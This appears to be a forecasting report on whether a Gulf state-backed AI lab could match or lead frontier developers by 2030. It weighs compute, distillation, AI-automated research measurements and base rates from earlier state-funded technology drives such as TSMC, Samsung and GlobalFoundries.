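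Abu Dhabi's national lab would have enough power in the high case, with 1.5 GW, but less than a quarter of what it needs in the middle case, with 200 MW. This plan is the most credible way for a state to turn chips into a lead, and a forecaster should raise the probability if a government reserves more than a gigawatt for its own lab. But the plan assumes that the leaders' methods become public within six months, that OpenAI does not make its final runs larger, and that the state's engineers can manage a larger run than they have ever attempted. Meta never released Behemoth, although its engineers had far more experience.

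### If others stop sharing

Leaders could keep their strongest models for themselves or for selected customers, which would stop followers from training on those models' outputs. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that some American labs are already slowing releases because of security risks. Losing distillation entirely would set a follower back by about a year if distillation cuts compute needs threefold, or by nearly eight months if it cuts them twofold. The setback would be smaller if followers could still distill from good open-weight models.

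Anthropic tried something like this in April 2026, when it restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected defenders because of its hacking ability. Five months later, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reported that Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.3 also had strong hacking abilities. The restriction did not stop followers for long, but it was a weak test because Z.ai's engineers could have learned from OpenAI's GPT-5.5, a public model that came out the same month as Mythos Preview and was nearly as good. On Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, Mythos Preview scored 165, GPT-5.5 scored 162 and GLM-5.3 scored 160.

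The measured lag is also too short because companies delay releases. SemiAnalysis notes that OpenAI took 218 days to release GPT-4 after it finished training, and estimates that about 114 days passed between the end of Mythos's training and the release of Fable 5. An open model four months behind the best public model may therefore be almost eight months behind the leading company's best internal model.

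An end to open releases would hurt a state with few researchers more than one with many, and companies have changed course before. Mark Zuckerberg wrote an essay in 2024 arguing for open models, but Meta's next major series began with closed ones. Alibaba publishes many models but keeps its best ones closed, while Baidu moved toward open releases after DeepSeek's success with R1. Abdullahi reports in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for safety work. The weights were public by mid-September. Governments may also intervene. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban on open weights in summer 2026 before deciding against it.

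The developers' reasons for publishing may not last either. According to *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026), Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after unveiling Kimi K3 because it did not have enough computing capacity. Publishing the weights lets other companies run the model on their own machines, but Moonshot would have less reason to give its best model away if it had enough chips to serve everyone itself.

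A state would keep any weights it had already downloaded, so its lab would still have a good base model and teacher. But the lab would have to make all later progress itself. If it improved at half the pace Moonshot did between July and November, its lag would grow by about four months a year. Moonshot could also draw on other labs' published work during those months, so a lab working alone would probably fall behind faster.

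## Allow for AI systems that do research themselves

Copying cannot put a lab ahead of the frontier, and the formula for research effort has so far counted labour in people. Both limits would weaken if a state could run AI systems that do researchers' work, because its chips would then supply the labour it lacks. Whitfill and Wu write a lab's research labour as

L = H + (A × K_inf) ÷ c

H is the number of human researchers, K_inf is the compute the lab spends on running AI models, A is the quality of its algorithms, and c is the compute that one AI researcher uses. The equation assumes that an AI can replace a human researcher completely. A lab with a tenth of the leader's staff could then make up the other nine tenths by running more copies, and its shortage of people would no longer matter, whatever the elasticity of substitution. No existing system can fully replace a researcher, so for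 now, whether capital and power can substitute for research talent depends on which parts of research AI can do and on who has the best AI.

### How much research AI did in 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimated how much of the company's own research and development AI performs. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 378 detailed categories. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of work, and a separate Claude model rated how far AI had taken it over, on a scale that Epoch AI devised. In August, Claude led 26 per cent of the work, up from under 1 per cent in February. Leading meant doing most of a task from a high-level instruction while people supervised.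 Claude was at least a collaborator on more than 90 per cent of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously.

The 26 per cent figure could be too high, because Claude graded Claude's work. It could also be too low, because Anthropic weights each category by the staff time it takes, so a task counts for less once Claude has taken over most of it.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months and that public models reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks.

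METR pays professionals to attempt the tasks and records their times. It then fits a curve to a model's success rate against task length, and the model's horizon is the length at which that rate is 50 per cent. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that the tasks are self-contained and easy to check, and that the professionals know as little about each project as a new hire would. A 27-hour horizon therefore does not mean that a model can replace 27 hours of an experienced researcher's work. Models do worse where success is hard to define. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful.

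Neither measure shows how much faster research goes. METR's staff spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic to estimate that. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on its own version of the ECI have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The estimate drops to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current speed-up. According to Globaia, the gain comes mainly from AI helping researchers, since AI cannot yet make highly significant autonomous contributions to the most important parts of model training.

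*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates that a doubling of overall progress implies about a tenfold boost to researchers. Capability depends on training compute as well as algorithms, so algorithms must be improving two to three times as fast as before. Finding better algorithms takes both experiments and labour, and if the two matter equally and σ = 1, a two- to threefold speed-up requires four to nine times the labour. Ideas also get harder to find as research accelerates, which raises the figure to about ten. Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold boost. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment, and calls the estimate very uncertain.

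### A model of research shared between people and AI

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* models the period in which AI does some research tasks and people do the rest. People can do every task, but AI can do only a share α (alpha) of them. The tasks are complements, so a lab that writes ten times as much code gains little if it chooses its experiments no better. In this model, σ measures how easily one research task can replace another, with a baseline value of 0.61.

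The AI labour available to a lab, X, is its compute for running models multiplied by their efficiency, measured in researchers. L now stands for human staff alone. If the lab's people do only the tasks that AI cannot, its research capacity is

R = [α^(1/σ) × X^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − α)^(1/σ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Once α exceeds X ÷ (L + X), the lab has too little AI labour to cover every task that AI can do. People then help with those tasks, and R equals L + X.

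AI can get cheaper, which raises X, or more capable, which raises α. Cheaper AI alone runs into a ceiling, because people still have to do the remaining tasks. Even with unlimited AI labour, R cannot exceed

L ÷ (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ))

At α = 0.26, the share of work that Claude led in August, the ceiling is 2.2 times what the staff could do alone. Reaching Cotra's factor of ten would take an α of at least 0.59, which is plausible if some of the work on which Claude only collaborates counts as automated. If AI only becomes more capable, R also eventually stops growing, because the same AI labour is spread over more tasks and R can never exceed L + X.

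The paper mainly examines whether AI progress could keep accelerating without more chips or staff. This would require both kinds of improvement to be fast enough, which happened in 49 per cent of its simulations, though the paper warns that this share is not a probability. Efficiency was the slower of the two in 80 per cent of the simulations. This matters to a compute-rich state because extra chips raise X just as better efficiency does. At the paper's baseline rate, efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year, so three times the leader's compute is worth about 14 months of efficiency progress. But extra chips do not improve α, which depends on the quality of the model.

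To estimate how quickly α rises, the paper assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none that are longer. From the lengths of METR's test tasks, it calculates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 per cent of the work that only people could do before. That rate looks too fast. With the horizon doubling every 3.6 months, α would have risen from 1 per cent in February to 78 per cent in August, but Anthropic's August estimate was 26 per cent. Part of the gap may arise because Anthropic's standard, that AI leads the work, is stricter than the paper's, that AI can do the task.

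### A state with many chips, few people and a weaker model

The table shows a state-backed lab's research capacity as a multiple of the leader's, assuming that the leader's AI supplies ten times as much labour as its staff and that the state-backed lab has a tenth as many staff. In the third column, the lab's model is 3.6 months older than the leader's, so by the paper's rule its people must do 2.5 times as large a share of the tasks, and each chip supplies about three quarters as much AI labour. The last column uses the 4 per cent of OpenAI's compute that an Emirati lab might have in the middle case.

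| Share of tasks only people can do at the leader | State has 3 times the compute, same model | State has 3 times the compute, older model | State has 4% of the compute, same model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| 20% | 0.44 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| 5% | 2.0 | 0.79 | 0.05 |
| 1% | 2.7 | 2.0 | 0.05 |

Without AI, every entry would be 0.1. A state with three times the compute and an equally good model gains at every stage, and it overtakes the leader by the time people are needed for only 5 per cent of tasks. With an older model, the state first falls further behind, because the leader's staff have handed most of their work to AI while the state's few researchers still do most of theirs. The gap closes only when people have almost nothing left to do.

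The older-model column depends heavily on the paper's rule. Anthropic's own figures rose by about 25 percentage points in six months, so a lag of 3.6 months might lower α by only 15 points. The first two entries in that column would then be 0.08 and 0.13, and the state would be about where it started. The 0.79 entry, by contrast, would fall to 0.18 if the leader's AI supplied a hundred times as much labour as its staff, because the tasks left to people would again hold the state back.

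The last column applies to the Gulf today. With 4 per cent of the leader's compute, the state's research capacity relative to the leader's falls from a tenth to about a twentieth under automation, because a shortage of chips replaces the shortage of people.

The model leaves out the compute that labs need for experiments, and including it would strengthen the case for chips. If AI labour became abundant everywhere and experiments were hard to replace with thinking, each lab's research would be roughly proportional to its compute. In the earlier formula, a σ of 0.3 made extra chips almost useless to a lab with few researchers. If both sides had unlimited AI labour, a state with three times its rival's compute would do three times as much research at the same σ. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a similar situation in its most extreme scenario, in which AI designs its own successors.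 The Decoder reports that only compute would limit the pace in that case.

Until then, automation makes each human researcher more valuable. At α = 0.6, a lab's ceiling is about ten times what its staff could do alone, so each experienced hire can raise it by as much as ten researchers would have before automation. A state that expects AI to replace researchers within a few years still has reason to recruit them now.

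### Why the leaders may pull further ahead

The leading companies use their best models before anyone else can. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), where RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, quotes Peter Wildeford as saying that the companies run their AI on something like 10,000 times as much compute as outsiders. That is a rough guess, and a government with a data centre is not a typical outsider. Wildeford's stronger point is that the acceleration at Anthropic is clear only when the scores include its unreleased models.

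Suppose AI multiplies the labour of the leader's researchers by ten and a state's lab gets no help from AI. At σ = 1 and equal weights, a lab with three times the compute and a tenth of the staff would have about 0.17 of the leader's research effort, instead of 0.55. Its long-run lag would grow from six or seven months to about 19. If the lab could rent models that multiplied its own researchers' labour by five, the lag would be about ten months. These figures assume that algorithmic efficiency triples each year. If it improves faster, the lab would need fewer months to cover the same gap in capability.

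Some of the leaders' advantage may never become public. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. The company said it was removing information "that could accelerate other AI developers", which includes followers in Abu Dhabi. Anthropic evidently thinks competitors could still learn something useful about how it uses AI in research.

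Followers may get nearly the same tools a few months later, but a delay puts them further behind when progress is faster. SemiAnalysis estimated a 114-day delay for Fable 5, which is roughly the time it takes the time horizon to double. If a leader moves at 1.9 times its old speed, it makes almost as much progress in three months as it used to make in six.

Another reply is that the tasks AI cannot do will cap the leaders' gains. METR's results support this, since the AI systems that beat skilled people at many coding tasks could not design a useful evaluation. In the model, however, the cap is proportional to staff, so a lab with a tenth of another's people and the same AI has a cap a tenth as high. Human bottlenecks would stop a leader from getting out of reach, but they would not help a state with few researchers catch up.

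How long this intermediate period will last is uncertain. Mowshowitz relays an extrapolation by the writer Benjamin Todd, in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and could be close to automating it fully by the end of that year. If that is right, AI research will stop needing people well before the Gulf has several gigawatts of AI data centres. A Gulf state would then be competing with leading developers that have far more chips and need just as few staff. If automation stalls at the tasks that need judgement, the state will have more time to build, but its shortage of researchers will still matter.

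### What a state could rent or download

A state-backed lab could use the strongest public models by renting AI agents from Anthropic or OpenAI and having its own staff direct them. But the lab's code and experimental results would then pass through a competitor's servers, and the supplier could refuse to serve the lab. The US government could also cut off access, as it did to Anthropic's best models in June 2026. A state that built its research around rented agents would lose most of its research workforce in such a shutdown.

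Nobody can switch off weights that a state has already downloaded, but the best open models are weaker than the ones the leaders use internally. Kimi K3.1 Pro is about seven months behind those, counting its 93-day public lag and the leaders' 114-day head start. The table's third row assumes that people do 5 per cent of the leader's tasks. In that case, a state with three times the compute would have about 0.2 of the leader's capacity using such a model, compared with 0.79 if its model were 3.6 months old.

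Running the agents is the easy part. A model like Kimi K3 needs an estimated 10^11 FLOP for each token. At 25 per cent utilisation, the first two buildings in Abu Dhabi could produce

180,000 × 10^15 × 0.25 ÷ 10^11 = 4.5 × 10^8 tokens per second

If each agent wrote 50 tokens a second, 1 per cent of the site would run 90,000 of them at once. The real number would be lower, because agents also use compute to read long documents and their own earlier work. A lab of 300 people could still run more agents than it could supervise.

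Quality is much harder to buy. The paper objects to treating research labour as a single quantity because no number of first-year computer-science students could replace Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Similarly, if an AI model cannot choose good experiments, the lab's staff must still choose them, even with 90,000 copies running. If a future model chose experiments better than the best people do, a state could rent or download the research taste it lacks, which would help it more than another gigawatt of power. The paper's model counts such an improvement only as higher efficiency, so it may understate how suddenly a compute-rich state could benefit.

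Rules on how developers use new models could also change the gap. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. If the leader released the model to customers at the start of the wait, a state could use it for its own research while the leader could not. By the paper's rule, if the wait cut 60 to 90 days from a 3.6-month head start, the share of tasks left to the state's people would fall from 2.5 times the leader's share to between 1.2 and 1.5 times.

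The state would lose this gain if the leader also delayed the public release until the wait was over, because the state would then get the model no earlier than the leader began to use it. The state would also lose any lead from starting early if the wait applied to its own lab. In either case, the leader could continue its research with the previous model, which may be stronger than anything the state could download.

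## Check the estimate against earlier state-funded technology drives

Earlier state-funded technology drives show how often similar programmes reached a given result. A forecaster can start from that base rate and adjust it for what is different about Abu Dhabi or Riyadh. The base rate reflects how governments behave over the ten or twenty years a drive can take, when oil prices fall, ministers change or customers buy elsewhere. Formulas, benchmark scores and company histories leave this out.

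### Choosing cases before looking at results

The forecaster should write down a rule for which programmes count and list the ones that fit before looking up how they ended. People who skip the rule tend to remember Taiwan's successful chip industry and Japan's Fifth Generation computer project, which is known as a failure, but forget Chartered Semiconductor. This state-backed chipmaker in Singapore started in the same year as Taiwan's TSMC and sold the same service, but never became an industry leader.

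The eight programmes below meet three criteria: a government or state fund financed them, foreign organisations led the technology at the start, and work began before 2015, so there has been time for results. All are well documented, so the sample favours large, dramatic programmes over quieter ones such as Britain's Alvey computing programme of 1984 to 1990.

The programmes are compared on money, local experts, imported experts, customers, access to foreign technology and years to a result. The three possible results are competence (a working product of the intended kind), parity (a product that matches the best on sale at the time) and leading (having the best product). These definitions are looser than the tests for AI models because no common index covers computers, chips and spacecraft.

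### Japan and France had engineers but few buyers

Japan's trade ministry launched the Fifth Generation project in 1982 to build computers for artificial intelligence. Its engineers chose logic programming, in which a programmer states facts and rules and the machine works out what follows, and ran the programs on many processors at once. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) puts the cost at ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million, and the core staff at around 100 young engineers. At the project's peak, about 500 people at contractors also worked on it, according to *General Report of the FGCS Folow-on Project* (Uchida, 1994).

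The engineers met many of their technical goals. They built machines with about 1,000 processors. Some programs sped up almost in proportion to the number of processors, and one of them later proved open problems in algebra. But ordinary workstations improved faster than expected. A ministry committee concluded that computer companies could not commercialise the results within a few years, and the ministry gave the software away. Watkins's *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan* reprints a June 1992 New York Times story reporting that the project had not produced technology that Japan's computer industry wanted.

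An outside assessment, *Evaluation of the FGCS Project*, blames a framework better suited to industrial development, with phases, milestones and hardware fixed in advance. Staffing made this worse, because companies lent engineers to the institute for a few years and recalled them just as they became experienced. An AI programme that fixed its methods in advance would have the same trouble. The UAE published its national AI strategy in 2017, the year Google researchers described the design behind modern language models, and no plan written then could have anticipated reasoning models.

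France began its Plan Calcul in 1966 for reasons that Gulf officials would recognise. Washington had refused to license large American computers for France's nuclear weapons work, and General Electric had bought control of Bull, France's biggest computer maker. President Charles de Gaulle's government set up a company, CII, which began by making an American design under licence. The state spent more than $100 million in the first five years. CII's largest machine, the Iris 80, performed about as well as some of IBM's large computers of the late 1960s, but IBM was already replacing them. CII sold about a hundred Iris 80s, while it and its successors sold nearly 8,000 of a small computer, the Mitra 15.

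The government had wanted a self-supporting industrial business, but *Plan Calcul* (2022), a study of the programme's archives, shows that the state became the funder, the entrepreneur and the client. A new president who disliked the plan took office in 1974, and two years later CII was merged into a group partly owned by the American company Honeywell. Guaranteed government orders had kept CII in business but did little to make it competitive. A Gulf government that required its ministries to use the national AI model would run the same risk.

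### Taiwan, South Korea and Singapore sold to the world

Taiwan bought its start in chips. In 1976 a government research institute licensed a manufacturing process from the American company RCA and sent engineers to RCA's plants to learn it. In 1985 the government recruited Morris Chang, who had spent 25 years at Texas Instruments, and in 1987 Chang founded TSMC to make chips that other companies designed. The state put up nearly half the capital, and the Dutch company Philips supplied more than a quarter, along with technology. TSMC roughly matched the best manufacturers around 2000. It took the lead in 2018, 42 years after the RCA licence, with chips of the 7-nanometre generation. (Chipmakers name each generation of manufacturing process by a length in nanometres, and a smaller number means more transistors in the same area.)

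South Korea was much quicker. Samsung entered the memory-chip business in 1983 with a design licensed from the American company Micron. It opened a laboratory in Silicon Valley under Korean-American engineers and ran a second team at home that learned from the first, much like the arrangement at Abu Dhabi's Institute of Foundation Models. The government steered cheap loans to the industry and paid for just over half of a joint research project that cost about $110 million. Samsung's first chip was about four years behind the leaders. The next three generations were two years, one year and six months behind, the fifth was level, and the sixth put Samsung in the lead in 1992.

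Singapore's Chartered had most of TSMC's advantages, including state capital, licensed technology, foreign managers and customers around the world. It became the third-largest contract chipmaker by revenue, but its processes trailed TSMC's, and in 2009 Abu Dhabi agreed to buy it for $1.8 billion. Counting Chartered alongside TSMC halves the success rate of contract chipmakers that states founded in 1987.

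GlobalFoundries, which absorbed Chartered, reports in its 2021 share prospectus that China and Taiwan's combined share of the world's chip capacity rose from almost nothing in 1990 to 37 per cent in 2020. It attributes the rise largely to government support, but it was seeking subsidies itself and so had an interest in that explanation. Capacity also measures how many chips a country can make, not how advanced they are.

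### China's chip fund

China set up its national chip fund in 2014 with 139 billion yuan and added two larger rounds in 2019 and 2024, for a total of almost $100 billion. The country already had many engineers and the world's largest market for chips. It also hired from abroad, including Liang Mong-song, who had worked on advanced processes at TSMC and Samsung before he joined the chipmaker SMIC as co-chief executive in 2017.

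The results differ by product. In flash memory, which stores data in phones and computers, the fund-backed company YMTC was selling chips as advanced as any in 2022. In processors, SMIC reached the 7-nanometre generation in a mass-market phone in 2023, five years after TSMC. SMIC had to use an older and costlier technique because the United States had persuaded the Dutch government to stop ASML from sending it an extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machine, which prints the finest patterns on a chip. ASML is the only maker of EUV machines, and a hundred billion dollars and many engineers did not quickly make up for the lack of one.

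### GlobalFoundries, the closest case

Abu Dhabi has already tried to buy a leading position in a technology. In 2009 a subsidiary of Mubadala, the fund that now backs G42, took over the factories of the American chip designer AMD, which needed the money, and created GlobalFoundries. GlobalFoundries then absorbed the chipmaker Chartered, and in 2015 it took over IBM's chipmaking business, including more than 2,000 engineers. IBM was so keen to leave manufacturing that it paid GlobalFoundries $1.5 billion to take the business.

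These purchases solved the talent problem in an unusual way, because whole teams changed employer without relocating. GlobalFoundries licensed the 14-nanometre process from Samsung, and by 2018 its most advanced factory, in New York State, was running at full capacity on it. Sales rose from $4.1 billion in 2013 to $6.2 billion in 2017. The engineers also developed their own 7-nanometre process. They were about to make the first customer chips in late 2018 and planned mass production for 2019, about a year behind TSMC.

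On 27 August 2018, GlobalFoundries put its 7-nanometre programme "on hold indefinitely" (GlobalFoundries, 2018). Eurofound, the EU agency that tracks job losses, recorded 900 planned job cuts. According to IEEE Spectrum's *GlobalFoundries Halts 7-Nanometer Chip Development*, only Intel, Samsung and TSMC were still competing to make the most advanced chips.

*GlobalFoundries Stops All 7nm Development* (Shilov and Cutress, 2018) attributes the company's decision mainly to scale. A new process costs billions to develop, and a chipmaker recovers that money by selling wafers, the silicon discs that are cut into chips. GlobalFoundries had one advanced factory, with a capacity of 60,000 wafers a month. Suppose a process costs $3 billion to develop and sells for five years. At full capacity, the factory would make 3.6 million wafers in that time, so development would cost about $830 per wafer. For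 a competitor with four times the output, it would cost about $210.

Customers were the next difficulty. AMD, the original client, had designed its first 7-nanometre product for TSMC. On the day GlobalFoundries withdrew, AMD announced that it would focus its whole 7-nanometre range there, in a statement that SemiWiki published. GlobalFoundries also could not have developed one more process and then stopped, because customers choose a manufacturer partly for its future processes. Its 14-nanometre business was also keeping machines busy, which left fewer for the new process.

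The owner, Mubadala, had also lost patience. It had spent well over $20 billion in ten years, and continuing would have cost another $10 to $15 billion. Its chief executive, Khaldoon Al Mubarak, had said earlier that year that the fund was moving from accumulating assets to making money from them.

Gary Patton, then GlobalFoundries' chief technology officer, insisted that the process itself worked. In an interview with Moore, *GlobalFoundries CTO on Why the Company Abandoned the “Bleeding Edge”*, he said that research costs were rising while each new generation had fewer customers. A company has good reason to describe a retreat as a business decision, and the first production runs had slipped from early 2018 to the end of the year. Shilov and Cutress leave open whether the delay mattered. Still, nobody has shown that the engineers failed, and the imported staff seem to have been good enough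 to follow the industry leaders closely.

After the retreat, GlobalFoundries' annual research spending fell from $926 million in 2018 to $476 million in 2020, according to SemiAnalysis' *GlobalFoundries $GFS IPO* (2021). IBM sued for the return of its $1.5 billion plus damages, because it had counted on GlobalFoundries to make its future processors. GlobalFoundries was still losing money in 2021, with a net loss of $301 million in the first half of the year (SiliconANGLE, 2021).

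SemiAnalysis is too harsh in treating the $22.4 billion that Mubadala had put in as lost. GlobalFoundries sold shares to the public that October at $47 each, which valued the company at about $25 billion. Mubadala kept 89.4 per cent, worth about $22 billion, so after 12 years it had roughly got its money back, with almost no return. But the UAE had gained little capacity of its own, because all of the company's factories were in the United States, Germany and Singapore.

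### Do the reasons for stopping apply to AI?

The problem of scale is greater for a frontier AI developer, which also has to recover a large fixed cost from its users. That cost is now far larger than the one Mubadala refused to pay, since Anthropic spends nearly $10 billion a quarter on compute alone. A state-backed lab that gives its model away cannot recover such sums, so the government needs other, lasting reasons to want the model.

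Competition for machines in the Gulf's data centres is also much like that inside the New York factory. The better the rental business does, the more it costs to move tenants out and make room for a national lab.

Customers are less of an obstacle in AI than in chipmaking. A chip designer needs years and a great deal of money to move a product between manufacturers, but a software company can often change its AI model in days. A new lab can therefore win customers quickly, though it can lose them just as fast. Patton's other worry, a shrinking market for the most advanced product, does not apply to AI, because demand for the best models has grown enormously. It did not apply to chips for long either, since Nvidia's AI processors now come from the kind of advanced process that GlobalFoundries gave up.

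Stopping would also be easier to reverse for an AI developer than for a chipmaker. GlobalFoundries expected to sell the two EUV machines it was installing, and a chipmaker that gives up its machines and most advanced engineers needs many years to return. An AI developer that fails still has usable chips, as Meta did when it hired a new team after Llama 4.

The purchase would be the hardest part to repeat. AMD and IBM sold factories they no longer wanted, while the owners of the leading AI companies think they own some of the most valuable businesses in the world. Even xAI, which was behind the leaders, sold for $250 billion. A Gulf fund could perhaps buy a struggling lab outright, if American regulators agreed, but the staff could resign the next day. AMD's and IBM's engineers could have resigned too, but in 2009 and 2015 no competitors were offering them $30 million a year.

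### A Mars probe and an atomic bomb

The UAE had almost no planetary scientists when it announced the Emirates Mars Mission in 2014. It hired a partner, the University of Colorado's space laboratory in Boulder, which had just led a NASA mission to study the Martian atmosphere. Emirati and American engineers built the probe, named Hope, together in Boulder, and a Japanese rocket launched it in July 2020. The mission cost about $200 million. Hope entered Mars orbit on 9 February 2021, making the UAE the fifth power to get there. NASA landed a car-sized rover carrying a small helicopter on Mars nine days later.

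The UAE's Hope Mars mission shows that a rich state with few experts can become competent on schedule by paying people who have done the job before to work with its own staff. The Boulder scientists had little reason to withhold what they knew, since planetary science depends on published data and the UAE was not their competitor. A leading AI company would have more reason to do so, because it would see an Emirati lab as a rival.

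The Manhattan Project is the best-known case of a state succeeding with both money and foreign scientists. The US government spent about $2 billion between 1942 and 1945, employed some 130,000 people at the peak and tested a bomb within three years. Its scientists included Enrico Fermi, Hans Bethe, Leo Szilard and Eugene Wigner, who were refugees or emigrants from Europe, and Britain sent a team that included James Chadwick, who discovered the neutron.

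Pay did little to attract these scientists. The Nazi government began dismissing Jewish academics, including Bethe, in 1933, and Fermi left Italy in 1938 because its new racial laws threatened his wife, who was Jewish. American universities offered them posts years before the Manhattan Project existed, alongside leading physicists such as Ernest Lawrence and Robert Oppenheimer. When the war came, many of the émigrés feared that Germany would build the bomb first. So the scientists had a reason to leave home, a strong community to join and a cause. The Gulf can offer at most a weak version of each, and the war with Iran now gives researchers a reason to stay away. The base rates exclude the Manhattan Project because the United States was already among the leaders in physics when it began.

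### How often each result occurred

| Programme and start | Money | Local experts at the start | Imported experts | Customers | Foreign technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan Calcul, 1966 | over $100 million in five years | many | few | mainly the French state | licensed at first |
| Taiwan, 1976 | nearly half of TSMC's starting capital | few | Chang and others with American experience | chip designers worldwide | licensed |
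| Fifth Generation, 1982 | about $417 million | many | few | almost none | open |
| South Korea, 1983 | cheap loans, half of a $110 million project | some | Korean engineers from America | computer makers worldwide | licensed |
| Chartered, 1987 | capital from a state-owned group | few | foreign managers | chip designers worldwide | licensed |
| GlobalFoundries, 2009 | over $20 billion | almost none | whole workforces | worldwide, but AMD left | bought and licensed |
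| Chinese chip fund, 2014 | almost $100 billion | many | some from Taiwan and South Korea | large home market | partly blocked |
| Emirates Mars Mission, 2014 | about $200 million | few | American university partner | none needed | open through the partner |

The next table gives the time each programme took to reach each result, counted from its start.

| Programme | Competence | Parity | Lead |
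|---|---|---|---|
| Plan Calcul | about 4 years | no | no |
| Taiwan | about 2 years | about 25 years | 42 years |
| Fifth Generation | within 10 years | no | no |
| South Korea | under 1 year | about 7 years | 9 years |
| Chartered | a few years | no | no |
| GlobalFoundries | bought at the start | about 7 years, with a licensed process | no |
| Chinese chip fund | existed already | about 8 years, in flash memory only | no |
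| Emirates Mars Mission | under 7 years | no | no |

All eight programmes reached competence. Two clearly reached parity, or four on a generous count, for a rate of 25 to 50 per cent. Two, or 25 per cent, eventually led. Spending does not distinguish the successes from the rest, since the two programmes that led were among the cheaper ones.

Taiwan and South Korea also both sold to demanding foreign customers from early on, licensed their first technology, and brought home people who had worked for American companies. Chartered had similar customers and licences, so those two conditions are not enough by themselves. The Gulf states would find it especially hard to bring people home, because few Emiratis or Saudis work at leading AI companies.

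Time matters more than any of this for a forecast with a deadline. The deadline of 31 December 2030 gives the Institute of Foundation Models less than six years from its founding. None of the eight programmes reached parity in six years, let alone the lead. Zero successes in eight does not mean a probability of zero. A standard correction, Laplace's rule, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure:

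(0 + 1) ÷ (8 + 2) = 10 per cent

If we count from Abu Dhabi's first Falcon models in 2023, the window is about seven and a half years. South Korea then counts as reaching parity, which makes the success rate 13 per cent before any correction. The rate rises to 25 per cent if GlobalFoundries also counts, since it used a licensed process. The success rate for taking the lead is still zero.

### How far the history can be trusted

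Eight cases are too few to rule out much. If the true chance of parity within six years were 31 per cent, all eight would still fail one time in 20. The estimate for eventual leadership is even less precise, because two successes in eight are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 3 to 65 per cent. The cases are also not fully independent, because GlobalFoundries bought Chartered and SMIC hired people whom TSMC had trained.

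Copying a rival is much easier in AI than in chipmaking, because models can be downloaded and factories cannot. State-funded AI programmes should therefore match the leaders more often than past technology programmes did, but not overtake them more often. If AI systems take over research, no earlier programme is a good guide to how much a shortage of experts will matter.

Samsung also brought out a new generation of memory only about every two years, while the Abu Dhabi institute released K2-V2 and K2 Horizon nine months apart. At that pace, the institute could have as many attempts by 2030 as Samsung needed to take the lead. Samsung roughly halved its lag with each of its first few generations. If the institute did the same from a lag of about a year, it would reach the three months required for parity in two more models, perhaps by early 2028. So far it has not matched that rate, because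 halving K2-V2's lag would have put K2 Horizon six to nine months behind the frontier instead of about a year.

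## Combine the evidence into a forecast

Earlier state-funded drives suggest that a new programme has about a 10 per cent chance of matching the leaders within six years. That figure doesn't account for how many chips a Gulf laboratory will control, whom it can hire and how much it can copy. Forecasters can include these factors by splitting each outcome into steps, estimating the probability of each step and multiplying the probabilities. The estimates below cover any Gulf state up to 31 December 2029, a year before the deadline in the outcome tests, so a lab has just over three years.

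### The chain for leading

A state-backed lab takes the lead only if three things happen:

P(leads) = P(compute) × P(researchers, given compute) × P(outruns the leaders, given both)

"Compute" means that the lab itself controls enough chips for frontier-scale training. "Researchers" means either experienced people or AI systems that can do their work. A first estimate might be 0.25 × 0.30 × 0.15, or about 1 per cent. A more generous estimate is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.3, or 9 per cent.

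The 0.25 for compute is too high. A lab with six-month-old methods would need about 0.85 GW to match OpenAI's final training runs in 2027, and more by 2029. Abu Dhabi has finished buildings for 0.2 GW, and foreign tenants will use most of that. The main doubt is whether a government will commit enough power to its own lab, because none has announced a contract or budget for it. Construction is a smaller obstacle, since SpaceX built up roughly a gigawatt in under two years. If the chance that a government makes such an all-out attempt is 0.15, and half of those attempts deliver the chips in time, the probability is 0.075. Other routes, such as renting abroad, raise it to about 0.10. To justify 0.25, a forecaster would have to think an all-out attempt about as likely as not.

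The 0.30 for researchers is probably too low, because it should be conditional on the lab already having the chips. The Gulf starts from a small base, with 0.7 per cent of the world's AI talent in the UAE and 0.4 per cent in Saudi Arabia, according to an index reported by Economy Middle East. But a lab with a gigawatt could offer each recruit more compute than almost any other employer, and Meta released a competitive model about a year after its hiring drive began. AI agents may also take over much of the researchers' work before 2029. The war with Iran and the distance from California make recruiting harder. Overall, 0.45 is a reasonable estimate.

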